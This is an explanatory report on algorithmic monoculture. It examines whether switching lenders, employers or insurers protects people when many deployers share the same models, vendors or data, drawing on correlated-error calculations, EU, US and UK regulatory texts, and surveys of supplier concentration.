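# Is switching providers a real safeguard when many deployers share the same models?

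## What must be true for switching to protect anyone?

Banks, employers, insurers and landlords use automated systems to help decide whom to accept, and those systems make mistakes. Exit, or switching in everyday speech, means leaving a firm or applying to another one in response to a bad decision. The familiar reassurance that people can switch assumes that the next firm will assess them afresh, but in some markets many firms buy their systems from a handful of suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes US hiring as such a market.

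Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. She would repay it, but the bank's scoring system gives low scores to anyone with uneven monthly income, so the bank turns her down. She then tries a second bank.

How much that second application helps depends on how the second bank makes its decision. Each bank is a deployer, meaning a firm or agency that uses an automated system to make decisions about people. Both banks may have bought their systems from the same vendor, a company that sells a decision system, score or report to many deployers. In that case, the electrician's details go through the same formula twice. Banks with different vendors may still rely on the same data, either because the vendors trained their systems on the same loan records or because both banks consult the same credit file. The vendors may also have built their products on the same foundation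 model, a large general model, such as a large language model, that developers adapt to many uses.

The term "algorithmic monoculture" covers all of these arrangements, in which many deployers rely on the same or similar models, vendors or data. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined it more narrowly, as deployers using the exact same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to include systems that are similar because their makers used common parts. The wider definition suits the electrician's problem better, because the second system can make the same mistake about her without being identical to the first. The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which deployers decide by different methods.

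Shared data can undermine switching even when providers don't share a model. In *Homeowner Alleges Shellpoint Wrecked His Credit While Accepting His Payments*, Romero (2026) reports a lawsuit against Shellpoint, a US mortgage servicer. The borrower alleges that Shellpoint reported him as severely delinquent for months while it took his payments during a loan modification, and that the reports block him from refinancing until at least October 2027. The three credit bureaus reportedly held three different versions of the loan, none of which matched the servicer's own records. If the allegations are true, a new lender would start from a false history even if its own model were excellent. The error has to be corrected before the data reaches a lender. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, a borrower usually has to contact both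 the bureau that issued the report and the company that supplied the data.

### Escape and discipline

Exit can help people in two ways. It lets them escape one firm's decision if the next firm decides differently, which is how the electrician gets her van. It can also discipline firms, because a firm that keeps losing good applicants loses money, finds out why and improves its system. The economist Albert Hirschman's account of exit is mostly about discipline.

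Escape and discipline protect different people, even though the same act of leaving sets off both. Escape helps the person who leaves, and it requires only one lender that decides differently. Discipline helps people who apply next year, perhaps long after the electrician has given up on the van, and it requires enough departures for the firm to notice them and trace them to its model. A market can provide either without the other. For example, a good borrower may escape to a rival that serves them well, while the bank that turned them away never learns of its mistake.

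A shared model threatens both. If the second bank also refuses the electrician, she gets no loan, and no competitor earns the interest that the first bank passed up. The first bank's results then look no worse than anyone else's.

### What escape requires

Switching protects people only if they have somewhere else to go. When a state agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person usually has no other agency to try. A market with many providers can have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to describe it, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck's severity depends on how wide a range of people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it binds, from a weak preference up to an absolute bar.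 If every mortgage lender rejects applicants below a certain credit score, that requirement is severe on both counts, and someone below it can't get a mortgage by switching lenders, however many there are.

The person also has to find an alternative and be able to afford it. Applications take time, and a loan at a much higher interest rate only partly makes up for being rejected elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that people who can submit more applications tend to be wealthier. They mean this as a caution against romanticising polyculture, since if persistent applicants do better, people who can afford to persist have an advantage. But it also limits how much switching can protect everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues note that repeated rejections may discourage people from looking for work and push some out of the labour force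 altogether, so some may stop applying before they reach an employer who would have hired them.

Switching also protects an applicant only if the alternative doesn't repeat the error, and applicants usually can't tell whether it will. Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, a job seeker who was rejected repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on a mental health condition and marked him down for it. Bommasani and colleagues write that someone who applies to two employers might reasonably expect two separate evaluations and therefore two chances. But if both employers use the same model, the applicant will get the same score from each.

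Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) point out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that a person who seems to get several tries, at a loan for example, may have something closer to one. They also show how lenders with separately built models can arrive at the same blind spot. Suppose a small group of applicants is creditworthy, but for reasons that only examples from that group would reveal. If the shared training data contain no member of the group, every lender's model may refuse all of them, because nothing in the data sets them apart. This can happen even when the models are highly accurate overall. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the population and the sample holds a thousand people, the chance that the sample misses the group entirely is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

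But repeated use of the same score does not always shut a person out. Much lending is a threshold decision, which accepts everyone who passes a set mark, so the same score leads to the same refusal. Hiring is more often a fixed-capacity decision, which fills a set number of places. Hedden and Raghavan imagine firms that hire one after another from the same ranked list. The first firm takes the top candidate, so the second hires the runner-up, whom the first rejected. The calculation that follows is about threshold decisions like the electrician's loan.

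### How fast the chances run out

Suppose each bank wrongly refuses a qualified applicant with probability p, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two banks' errors. ρ is 0 if their errors are statistically unrelated and 1 if they always wrongly refuse the same applicants.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of language models that judge the same claims, but the formula they use holds for any two deciders. The probability that both err is a sum of two terms. One is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the other is the extra overlap from correlation. When both banks have the same error rate, the sum is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the figure that matters to someone whom the first bank has already refused, the chance that the second bank refuses as well:

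p + ρ(1 − p)

If each provider has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing someone (p = 0.3) and their errors are unrelated, a person refused by one provider has a 30% chance of being refused by the next. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, that chance rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. With identical models, it is 100%.

With more than two banks, the correlation between pairs no longer determines the answer, so the calculation needs a model of the whole market. The beta-binomial is a standard choice. It works like an urn that starts with 3 black balls and 7 white ones. Each bank draws a ball, and black means refusal. The ball then goes back with ten more of the same colour. The first bank refuses with probability 30%. If it does, the urn holds 13 black balls out of 20, so the second bank refuses with probability 65%. The probability rises to 77% (23 out of 30) after two refusals and 82.5%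 (33 out of 40) after three. Adding ten balls each time corresponds to ρ = 0.5, while adding none makes the banks independent.

In this model, nothing about the applicant changes between banks, although the urn might suggest that each refusal harms her record. The same numbers result if every qualified applicant has a personal refusal rate from the start, unknown to her, and each refusal is further evidence that hers is high. With an average of 30% and ρ = 0.5, these rates cluster near 0% and 100%. About 43% of qualified applicants have a rate below 10% and are seldom refused. Just under 8% have a rate above 90%, so almost every bank would refuse them.

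In symbols, the chance that all of k banks refuse a qualified applicant is the product, for i running from 0 to k − 1, of

(p(1 − ρ) + iρ) / ((1 − ρ) + iρ)

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori derive this result in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*. Each factor is the chance of another refusal after i refusals. For p = 0.3, the product is as follows.

| Banks tried | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | Identical models (ρ = 1) |
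|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 3.8% | 10.6% | 30% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 30% |

These percentages are shares of all qualified applicants, most of whom never need to switch. Switching matters to the 30% whom the first bank turns away. If errors were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 of that group would still have no loan after four more applications. At ρ = 0.5, about 35 in 100 would have none.

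The value of 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement from lending. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.36 between the errors of different language models in most of their comparisons. Their models were judging whether factual claims were true, which is a very different task from judging loan applicants. But the column for 0.25 shows that even a correlation of that size would do a lot of harm, because all five banks would refuse about fifteen times as many qualified people as they would if their errors were independent.

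For more than two banks, the exact percentages depend on the choice of model as well as on p and ρ. Hisakado and colleagues also discuss a model, developed for loan defaults, in which the correlation between the next two outcomes stays the same however many failures have come before. In the beta-binomial it shrinks. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that every bank rejects an applicant under the loan-default model is about 16% for three banks, close to the table's figure, but 14% for five, and it never falls below about 13%. Some people would therefore never be accepted, whereas under the beta-binomial a very persistent applicant eventually is. Measurements on pairs of banks cannot show which model is right. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) adds that the beta-binomial rests on assumptions that no one can verify, including the assumption that the personal rates follow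 a beta curve.

Assuming independence gives worse estimates than the beta-binomial. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tests both approaches on repeated judgments by language models, using human labels as the check. Treating the judgments as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. The beta-binomial underestimated it in 26 of the 42 and was typically off by 13 points. That is still a large error, so the table is more useful as a guide to direction and rough size than as a forecast.

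Error rates matter as well as correlation. If every bank uses a shared model that wrongly refuses 2% of qualified applicants, those 2% can't get a loan anywhere. Three fully independent banks that each wrongly refuse 30% leave 2.7% without a loan, and many more people are refused at least once along the way. With five such banks, only 0.24% go without, which is better than the shared model. So a good shared model can protect people better than a few bad independent ones, depending partly on how many banks an ordinary applicant can realistically try.

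### Same decision, same mistake?

So far we have assumed that every applicant is qualified, so every refusal is an error. Real records seldom show who was qualified, so we can usually tell only that two banks refused the same person, not whether either was wrong.

Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems make about the same people or cases more often than chance would produce. Correlated decisions are not enough to show them, since two banks that never made mistakes would agree about every applicant. Gorbett and colleagues similarly warn that agreement between models can reflect shared correctness as well as shared error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a question with three wrong options, blind guessing among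 them would produce a match a third of the time, so a rate well above that points to a shared source of error.

Researchers who study markets rather than test questions mostly count refusals, and they distinguish systemic rejection from systemic exclusion. A person is systemically rejected if every deployer they applied to refused them. Systemic exclusion is more serious and means that every deployer in the market would refuse them, including those they never tried. The electrician with two refusals has been systemically rejected, but she can't tell from two applications whether she is also systemically excluded. In Kim and colleagues' formal definition of exclusion for hiring, each firm ranks all the applicants and interviews a fixed top fraction, and a person is excluded if they fall below the cutoff at every firm. If each firm interviews its top quarter and the rankings are unrelated,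 the excluded share should be 0.75 raised to the power of the number of firms, which is about 6% with ten firms and 0.3% with twenty.

Some people will collect a run of refusals by bad luck alone, so any claim about monoculture needs a comparison with chance, which figures like these supply. The baseline of independence is the rate of systemic rejection we would expect if each deployer's decision were statistically unrelated to the others. Bommasani and colleagues explain it with four applicants. The observed rate is how often firms X, Y and Z all refuse applicant A. The baseline is how often X refuses B, Y refuses C and Z refuses D, where B, C and D are different people picked at random. The firms are equally strict in both calculations, which differ only in whether the refusals land on one person. When the observed rate is higher, as it was in their hiring data, the market shows outcome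 homogenization, meaning that the same people receive the same result from many deployers. In the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate by the expected one, so a ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For the qualified loan applicants in the table, at ρ = 0.5, the ratio is about 5.5 with three banks and about 44 with five.

A ratio above 1 still does not prove that anyone made a shared mistake. Suppose 1,000 people apply to two banks, and 800 of them are qualified. Both banks correctly refuse all 200 unqualified applicants. Each also wrongly refuses 30% of the qualified ones, independently of the other, so both refuse 72 qualified people and 272 people in total. Each bank refuses 440 of the 1,000 applicants, so the baseline for refusals by both is only about 194. The observed figure is about 40% above the baseline, even though the banks' errors are independent,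 because both correctly refuse the same 200 people.

For that reason, the measure in the 2022 paper can count either errors or all refusals. The paper also acknowledges that some people can be justifiably refused everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Counting errors is the better test of whether switching protects people, but it requires knowing who was qualified. In lending that is hard to know, because a bank learns whether someone repays only after it has made the loan. If every bank refuses the electrician, none will learn that she would have repaid.

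## Where do laws and regulators count on people being able to leave?

Laws and official guidance mostly use people's ability to leave as a test of how serious a harm is. A harm counts as more serious if the person had no reasonable way to get away from it. That makes sense, but "getting away" can mean several things, and official texts often don't distinguish between them.

The electrician can change provider by applying to another bank, or opt out of automation by asking her own bank to decide without the scoring system. She can also contest the decision by asking the bank to correct or reconsider it.

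A shared model mainly weakens switching providers as a safeguard. If a loan officer at an applicant's own bank sets the model's score aside, it doesn't matter how many other banks use that model, although the officer may still read the same credit file. Applicants can contest a decision without having another provider to turn to, but a successful challenge may change only one bank's decision. Rights to human review, such as those in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, concern opting out and contesting, so a later section covers them.

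### The OECD's checklist

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, publishes the *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, a non-binding checklist for describing AI systems. In a consultation draft, the OECD (2021) said the framework was meant to help policymakers classify systems by their potential impact on public policy.

The final version from the OECD (2022) has more than thirty criteria. One of them, "optionality and redress", covers whether users can "opt out, e.g. switch systems" and whether they can challenge or correct the output. An OECD (2021) slide deck had already listed optionality among 20 core criteria, but it mentioned only opting out and challenging the output, not switching. So the OECD thought the matter important but gave the criterion no particular weight. Putting leaving and contesting under one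 heading also makes it easy to record that people have a choice without recording whether they can leave or contest the output.

The word "users" in the question about switching is also a problem, because the OECD has separate criteria for the users who interact with a system and the people it affects. At a bank, the loan officer interacts with the scoring system, and the electrician applying for a loan is affected by it. Read literally, the question covers only the loan officer's ability to switch.

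In *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems*, Tolan, Hupont and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre called the draft's levels of user choice an "over-simplification". They wanted an extra level for systems that only prepare material for a human decision, such as software that extracts relevant features from medical data for a clinician, who then decides. This objection also concerns professional users. It is about how much discretion the clinician has, and doesn't address whether a patient could go to another hospital. The researchers were giving their own expert views, not the Commission's official position.

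"Switch systems" is still a better phrase than "switch providers", because someone who moves between two banks that use the same scoring system has changed provider but not system. The OECD checklist also covers most of the facts needed to notice this, including how widely a system is deployed, whether a third party manages the model, and whether the model is universal or tailored to the deployer's own data. A widespread, universal model run by a third party nearly meets the definition of algorithmic monoculture. But no question in the checklist connects those answers to the one about switching.

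### Opting out of an outcome under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to that list if it falls within an area the annex already covers and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. When the Commission assesses the risk, it must consider eleven criteria.

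Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act lists criteria the European Commission must consider when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the high-risk list. One criterion, in point (g), is how far people depend on the outcome that the AI system helps produce, in particular because, for practical or legal reasons, it is "not reasonably possible to ...".

This wording fits the electrician's case better than the OECD's because it covers anyone who might be harmed, whether or not they use the system. It also concerns escaping an outcome, and leaving one firm isn't enough for that if the others rely on the same score. The Commission could therefore read 2(g) as covering shared models. Two neighbouring criteria would support that reading: how widely a system is used, and whether it can harm many people or affect one group especially badly. However, none of the eleven criteria requires the Commission to check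 whether the alternatives run on the same model.

Article 7 also separates routes that the OECD combines. One criterion is whether a human can override the system, and another is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission must also consider imbalances of power between deployers and the people affected, and whether existing EU law provides effective redress other than claims for damages. The article does not rank these factors, so the Commission could classify a use as high-risk even if people can easily opt out of it.

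The article guides the Commission when it edits the list of uses that carry extra duties. It does not give the electrician a right to an alternative or require a bank to show that she had one. The same criteria apply when the Commission considers taking a use off the list, so it could treat the fact that leaving appears easy as a reason to lift the extra duties. A mistaken belief that people have real alternatives would do the most harm in that decision, although the Commission may remove a use only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

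Article 7 applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws cover. No practice yet shows how the Commission will read paragraph 2(g).

### Could consumers have avoided the harm?

The ability to leave matters more in US consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair" practices. The FTC, which enforces the ban, explained in a letter to two senators that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition (FTC, 1980). Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994. A practice is therefore not unfair if consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, however large it was.

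The Commission relied heavily on consumers' ability to avoid harm because, it wrote, "Normally we expect the marketplace to be self-correcting". It expected consumers to survey the alternatives and avoid the bad ones, and it mostly brought cases where a seller had obstructed that choice. In one case, a company's staff dismantled home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts. The Commission also limited what it expected of consumers, noting that although they could in some sense avoid any injury by hiring experts to test every product or by going to court, this may cost too much to be practical.

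In *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, the legal scholar Luke Herrine links the usual reading of the test to consumer sovereignty, the idea that ordinary shopping keeps firms in line if consumers know what they want and firms have to compete for them. This view of what consumer law is for relies on customers being able to leave.

The Commission did not always consider avoidability. Its 1964 rule on cigarette labelling listed public policy, ethics and substantial injury as the factors for judging whether a practice was unfair. In 1978 it proposed restrictions on television advertising to children, and business and Congress reacted so strongly that the Commission nearly lost its power over unfair practices. Herrine describes the 1980 letter as an attempt to save that power by defining it more clearly.

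People draw different lessons from this history. A speech published by the FTC (2003) says the Commission misused the power in the 1970s and alarmed Congress, but adds that it has also wrongly avoided using it. Herrine blames the later caution on Reagan-era and later officials, who read the test as an instruction to trust markets. He argues that nothing in the statute requires that reading. The letter's remark about self-correcting markets supports those officials, as he partly concedes, but he considers such phrases too vague to set a standard and notes that the letter isn't binding.

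Herrine would treat avoidability as a matter of degree. Market consolidation, switching costs, racial discrimination and sparse services in rural areas can leave people with fewer options, so regulators have to decide how much effort they can fairly expect of them. For some harms, he thinks regulators should expect very little. If staff at one local business shout homophobic abuse, gay customers could probably go elsewhere, but he argues that the law shouldn't expect them to. On this view, a good alternative does not always excuse the firm that caused the harm.

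The 1980 letter describes shoppers choosing among sellers who want their business. With loans and jobs, the lender or employer also has to accept the applicant, a difficulty the letter does not address. The electrician can compare every bank in the country, but she still needs one of them to lend to her.

### What scholars make of avoidability in algorithms

Selbst and Barocas, in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, think that biased AI systems easily meet the condition that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm. Most developers and vendors do not test their systems for bias, let alone publish the results, so consumers can't comparison shop. They have even less choice when an employer or lender they may have to deal with buys the system.

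Making vendors publish their test results might help people choose in a market with varied systems. But if the banks share a model, the electrician would learn only that every bank uses the system that turned her down.

Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic UDAP* (UDAP stands for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices") that a lender accused of unfair discrimination might argue that borrowers could have avoided the harm. Scholars and regulators have replied that discrimination is unavoidable by definition, since people can't change their race to get a better result. Gillis and colleagues add that the discriminatory effects of algorithms are hard to spot or evade because algorithms are opaque and increasingly widespread and alike.

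They make this last point in passing and do not test it. They train hundreds of models on three public datasets, covering incomes, German credit and Boston mortgages, and compare how the unfairness test and US discrimination law might judge models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. The simulation covers the size of the harm and whether less harmful models are available, but not whether people could avoid the harm, which would depend on details it doesn't contain. The paper therefore gives a plausible reason to doubt that people can switch away from a biased model, but doesn't show how often they can't.

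Official support for the argument has also weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's manual for its examiners no longer includes a statement that consumers cannot reasonably avoid discrimination. In 2023, a federal court struck down the bureau's attempt to cover discrimination in the manual, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

### Escaping a personalised price

Customers' ability to avoid a price remains central to the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The draft, dated 19 August, concerns businesses that use personal data to charge different customers different prices. The Commission reasons that people who don't know a price is personalised can't take steps to avoid it, such as browsing privately, going to a retailer that charges everyone the same price, or deciding not to buy. Its main remedy is therefore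 disclosure. Where customers would expect a common price, a business should state clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis, and with what types of data.

The retailer that the Commission offers as a way out is a real alternative because it sets its prices by a different method. But the draft does not address what happens if every nearby retailer personalises its prices, perhaps with the same software. Shoppers would then learn from the disclosure about a practice they could not escape. The Commission takes no position for now on whether some personalised pricing is unfair even when a business fully discloses it.

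In one of the draft's examples, a ride-hailing company charges a customer more because data show that they have none of its competitors' apps on their phone. The company treats a sign that the customer is unlikely to leave as a reason to raise the price. The Commission lists this among cases that would raise legal concerns if the company did not adequately disclose it.

The draft treats credit and insurance differently because their prices have to depend on the individual's risk, but it points to credit reporting law as a model for disclosure. A company that relies on a credit report to refuse someone or charge them more must notify them, and they can then check the report for errors. This would mainly help the electrician contest the decision, which would be valuable if her file were wrong. But if the file is accurate and the model misjudges uneven income, she has no error to correct. The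 notice also wouldn't tell her which other banks use the same model.

The statement is still a proposal, and by its own terms it binds neither the Commission nor the public.

### When people cannot do without insurance

People may be free to leave a firm but not a market. Drivers, for example, can usually change motor insurer, but the law requires them to have cover from someone.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, issued on 6 August 2025, takes customers' ability to leave into account. It tells national supervisors what to expect of insurers that use AI. Insurers are asked to assess the possible impact of each system and match their safeguards to it. The factors they are asked to consider include whether the system is used in a line of insurance that is compulsory or important for customers' financial inclusion, how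 many customers it affects, how sensitive the data are and how autonomously it acts.

In effect, EIOPA asks insurers to take more care where people cannot go without insurance. That helps a driver, but it doesn't establish whether other insurers would treat the driver differently. In a separate passage, EIOPA holds insurers responsible for the systems they buy from outside suppliers and expects them to obtain information about each system's training data and limitations. An insurer could do all of this properly without finding out that its main competitors use the same supplier.

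EIOPA also wants customers to be able to complain and seek redress, and thinks insurers' existing complaints procedures will normally be enough. Its opinion adds no new legal requirements and does not cover systems that the AI Act already treats as high-risk, including those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

### Two views of switching in one review

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, lists low switching among the long-standing weaknesses that AI could help fix. Others are that only about 9% of people take traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. AI tools could compare products, explain them and eventually do the switching for customers. Mills expects easier switching to be one of the main effects in retail banking.

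Mills also warns that firms' dependence on similar models, datasets and infrastructure providers could lead to "correlated behaviour, herding, opacity and common points of failure" across the financial system. A fault or change in one widely used model could quickly affect many firms. Mills describes this as a broader challenge than the threat to financial stability that regulators usually mean by systemic risk. He wants supervisors to look beyond individual firms, monitor shared models and identify harms that no single firm can see.

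Measures to encourage switching are aimed largely at people who could get a better deal but haven't looked for one. A saver with money in a poor account can move to another bank and may only need a reminder. The electrician, however, has already looked, and banks refuse her. An AI tool could send her application to ten lenders in a minute, but that would help only if they assessed her differently.

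More switching could therefore make a market look healthier without helping the people a shared model excludes. Supervisors could detect this through the monitoring Mills recommends if they compared refusals across lenders as well as watching for technical failures. The authority's board and executives decide whether any of this happens.

### Is switching ever enough on its own?

None of these texts states that being able to switch is enough to protect people. Most give leaving a smaller role than it has in the familiar reassurance that people can go elsewhere, and most also mention some way to challenge a decision. The table shows which routes for leaving or challenging a decision appear in the texts that set out a test or a list of criteria.

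| Text | Changing provider | Opting out of automation | Contesting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2022 | Switching systems | Opting out | Challenging or correcting the output |
| AI Act, Article 7 | Only as a way to escape the outcome | Possibility of human override | Reversibility and legal redress |
| FTC, 1980 | Choosing among available alternatives | None | Legal action, which may be too expensive |
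| FTC, 2026 draft | Choosing a retailer with common prices | Private browsing, avoiding data collection | Disputing inaccurate data |
| EIOPA, 2025 | Indirectly, through compulsory and essential cover | None | Complaints and redress |

The US unfairness test comes closest to treating the ability to switch as a sufficient safeguard. If the Federal Trade Commission or a court decides that people could reasonably have avoided an injury by going elsewhere, the unfairness claim fails, even if complaining to the firm would have been useless. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, could still apply. Because the test requires that people could "reasonably" have avoided the injury, someone could also argue that switching to a provider with the same model doesn't count.

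None of these texts requires anyone to collect the facts needed for that argument. An official deciding whether the electrician could have been accepted by another bank would have to know which scoring systems the other banks use, where those systems' data come from and how often the banks refuse the same people.

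## What do deployers share, and why do they converge?

An automated decision about a person depends on the data that trained the model, sometimes a foundation model, the vendor's product, the deployer's settings, and the cloud computers that run everything. Two banks can share any of these and differ in the rest. Some kinds of sharing would make the second bank repeat the first bank's mistake about the electrician, while others would only make both banks' systems go down at the same time.

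### Which layers repeat a mistake?

Shared training data can give separately built models the same blind spot, as in Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold's example of a small group missing from the records. Hiring models can share part of their training data. The vendor pymetrics screens applicants through online games and trains models for individual clients. According to Bommasani and colleagues, each model uses at least 50 of the client's own staff in the role as examples of good candidates, and random profiles from the vendor's database as contrasting examples. The models differ because the staff do, but the contrasting examples all come from the same pool.

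Firms can also share the data they use to assess a particular applicant. pymetrics reuses a person's game results if they apply for another position on its platform within 330 days. Someone who plays badly because they are ill will take the same poor results to the next employer, even if that employer has its own model. Lenders similarly share data about borrowers through credit bureaus.

Products that share a foundation model repeat the same mistake only if they rely on the model for the judgement that went wrong. If two vendors use the same language model to pick out promising CVs, both may wrongly reject a CV that it misreads. If they use it only to write rejection letters, their decisions remain separate. Brand names don't show whether products share a model. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, powered ChatGPT and Windows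 Copilot, and that Perplexity used it too.

Deployers repeat each other's mistakes most directly by sharing a vendor's product, but two clients of one vendor may have different models. At pymetrics, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, while others served a single employer.

Settings matter too, especially the cut-off score. By default, pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some clients sort people into three colours or five tiers. Suppose three lenders buy the same credit score and accept applicants above 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. All three refuse anyone below 0.5, so the two stricter lenders give those people no extra chance. An applicant who scores 0.45 needs a more lenient lender, and someone who scores 0.1 probably needs a lender with a different model. Two lenders that apply a cut-off of 0.5 to unrelated scores are no more likely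 than chance to refuse the same people.

Sharing a cloud host usually exposes deployers only to the same outages. If the host fails, both banks may be unable to process applications, which could be serious for someone who needs money that day. But once the service returns, each bank's model gives the electrician the score it would have given her without the outage. A cloud company can affect the decision itself if it also supplies the model. Google, for instance, sells cloud services and makes the Gemini models.

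UK regulators have so far concentrated on outages. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", suppliers whose services the financial system depends on. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that oversight of these suppliers was due to start on 13 July 2026 and is limited to resilience. This oversight could make a common outage less likely without changing which customers banks refuse.

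### How concentrated are the suppliers?

According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They also report that, as of May 2023, over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue. At that rate, two Fortune 100 companies picked at random would both be HireVue clients more than a third of the time. However, these figures don't show how many clients use the same model.

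The business software company Workday (2026) said in May 2026 that more than 65% of the Fortune 500 used its products. That figure counts customers for any of them, including accounting software, so it is weak evidence of how many use Workday for hiring.

Worldwide revenue figures show a much less concentrated market. According to Apps Run The World's *Worldwide Applicant Tracking Systems Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M* (2025), the ten largest vendors of software for managing job applications took 51.1% of revenue in 2024, and the leader, iCIMS, took 10.7%. Two employers picked at random in proportion to their spending would therefore have the same vendor at most about 11% of the time. But the market is consolidating. SAP has bought SmartRecruiters, another of the top ten, and in July 2025 Workday was buying Paradox, which makes a recruiting assistant. The revenue figures cover tracking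 software, which often includes automated screening but doesn't always decide who gets through.

The HireVue figure is older, but it is probably the better guide for someone applying to large US companies. An applicant to small firms in several countries would be less likely to encounter the same vendor twice.

In finance, the best current source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, whose latest edition came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems they listed, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material (those with the greatest impact), the third-party share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators warn that changes in who responded and what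 the survey covered limit such comparisons.

The rise to 53% also looks less dramatic because highly material systems became a smaller share of all reported systems. Wraight notes that they made up only about 7% in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although their number grew. Highly material third-party systems therefore fell from about 5.6% to 3.7% of all reported systems. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so the percentages reflect a few large firms more than the typical firm.

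More importantly for switching, a third-party share doesn't measure concentration. If 39% of systems came from hundreds of small vendors, few firms would share a vendor. The 2026 survey does show concentration in cloud and computing, where the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. But sharing that layer is the least likely to make firms repeat the same mistake about a person.

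A more relevant figure comes from the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), to which 118 firms responded. Firms named their top three outside suppliers of models, and three companies accounted for 44% of all the names given, up from 18% in 2022. For data suppliers, the top three accounted for 33%, up from 25%. Both figures count mentions, regardless of how many customers each system affected. The model figure also covers AI models of every kind, and foundation models made up only 17% of the AI uses firms reported that year.

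Foundation models have spread since then, and the best-known ones come from a few companies. Consumer Reports names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as makers of some of the most popular. *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that OpenAI was not far behind Anthropic in those businesses' spending on AI tools. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, mostly runs on foundation models. It made up 56% of the AI systems in the Bank's 2026 survey, according to DIGIT.

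Much of this use doesn't involve decisions about customers. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of reported systems in 2026, more than any other area. Of the firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks for a user), no more than 9% used them, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes. A few companies supply many of the foundation models in UK finance, but lenders don't yet seem to rely on those models alone to decide many loan applications.

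### Why can't outsiders see what is shared?

An applicant who plays pymetrics games may notice the vendor's name, but nothing on the screen shows whose data trained the model, what the cut-off is, or which other employers use the same model. The electrician probably knows even less, because a bank can run a scoring system without her ever seeing it.

The bank may not know much more. Wraight reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Firms responding to the Bank of England's 2024 survey also expected growing risks from "hidden" models embedded in other products, and a firm can't disclose that it shares a model if it doesn't know it is using one.

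Regulators can ask firms questions that applicants can't, but their surveys don't yet collect enough detail to settle the matter. A list of each firm's main suppliers can show that two banks buy from the same company, but not whether they use the same model for the same type of loan or set a similar cut-off.

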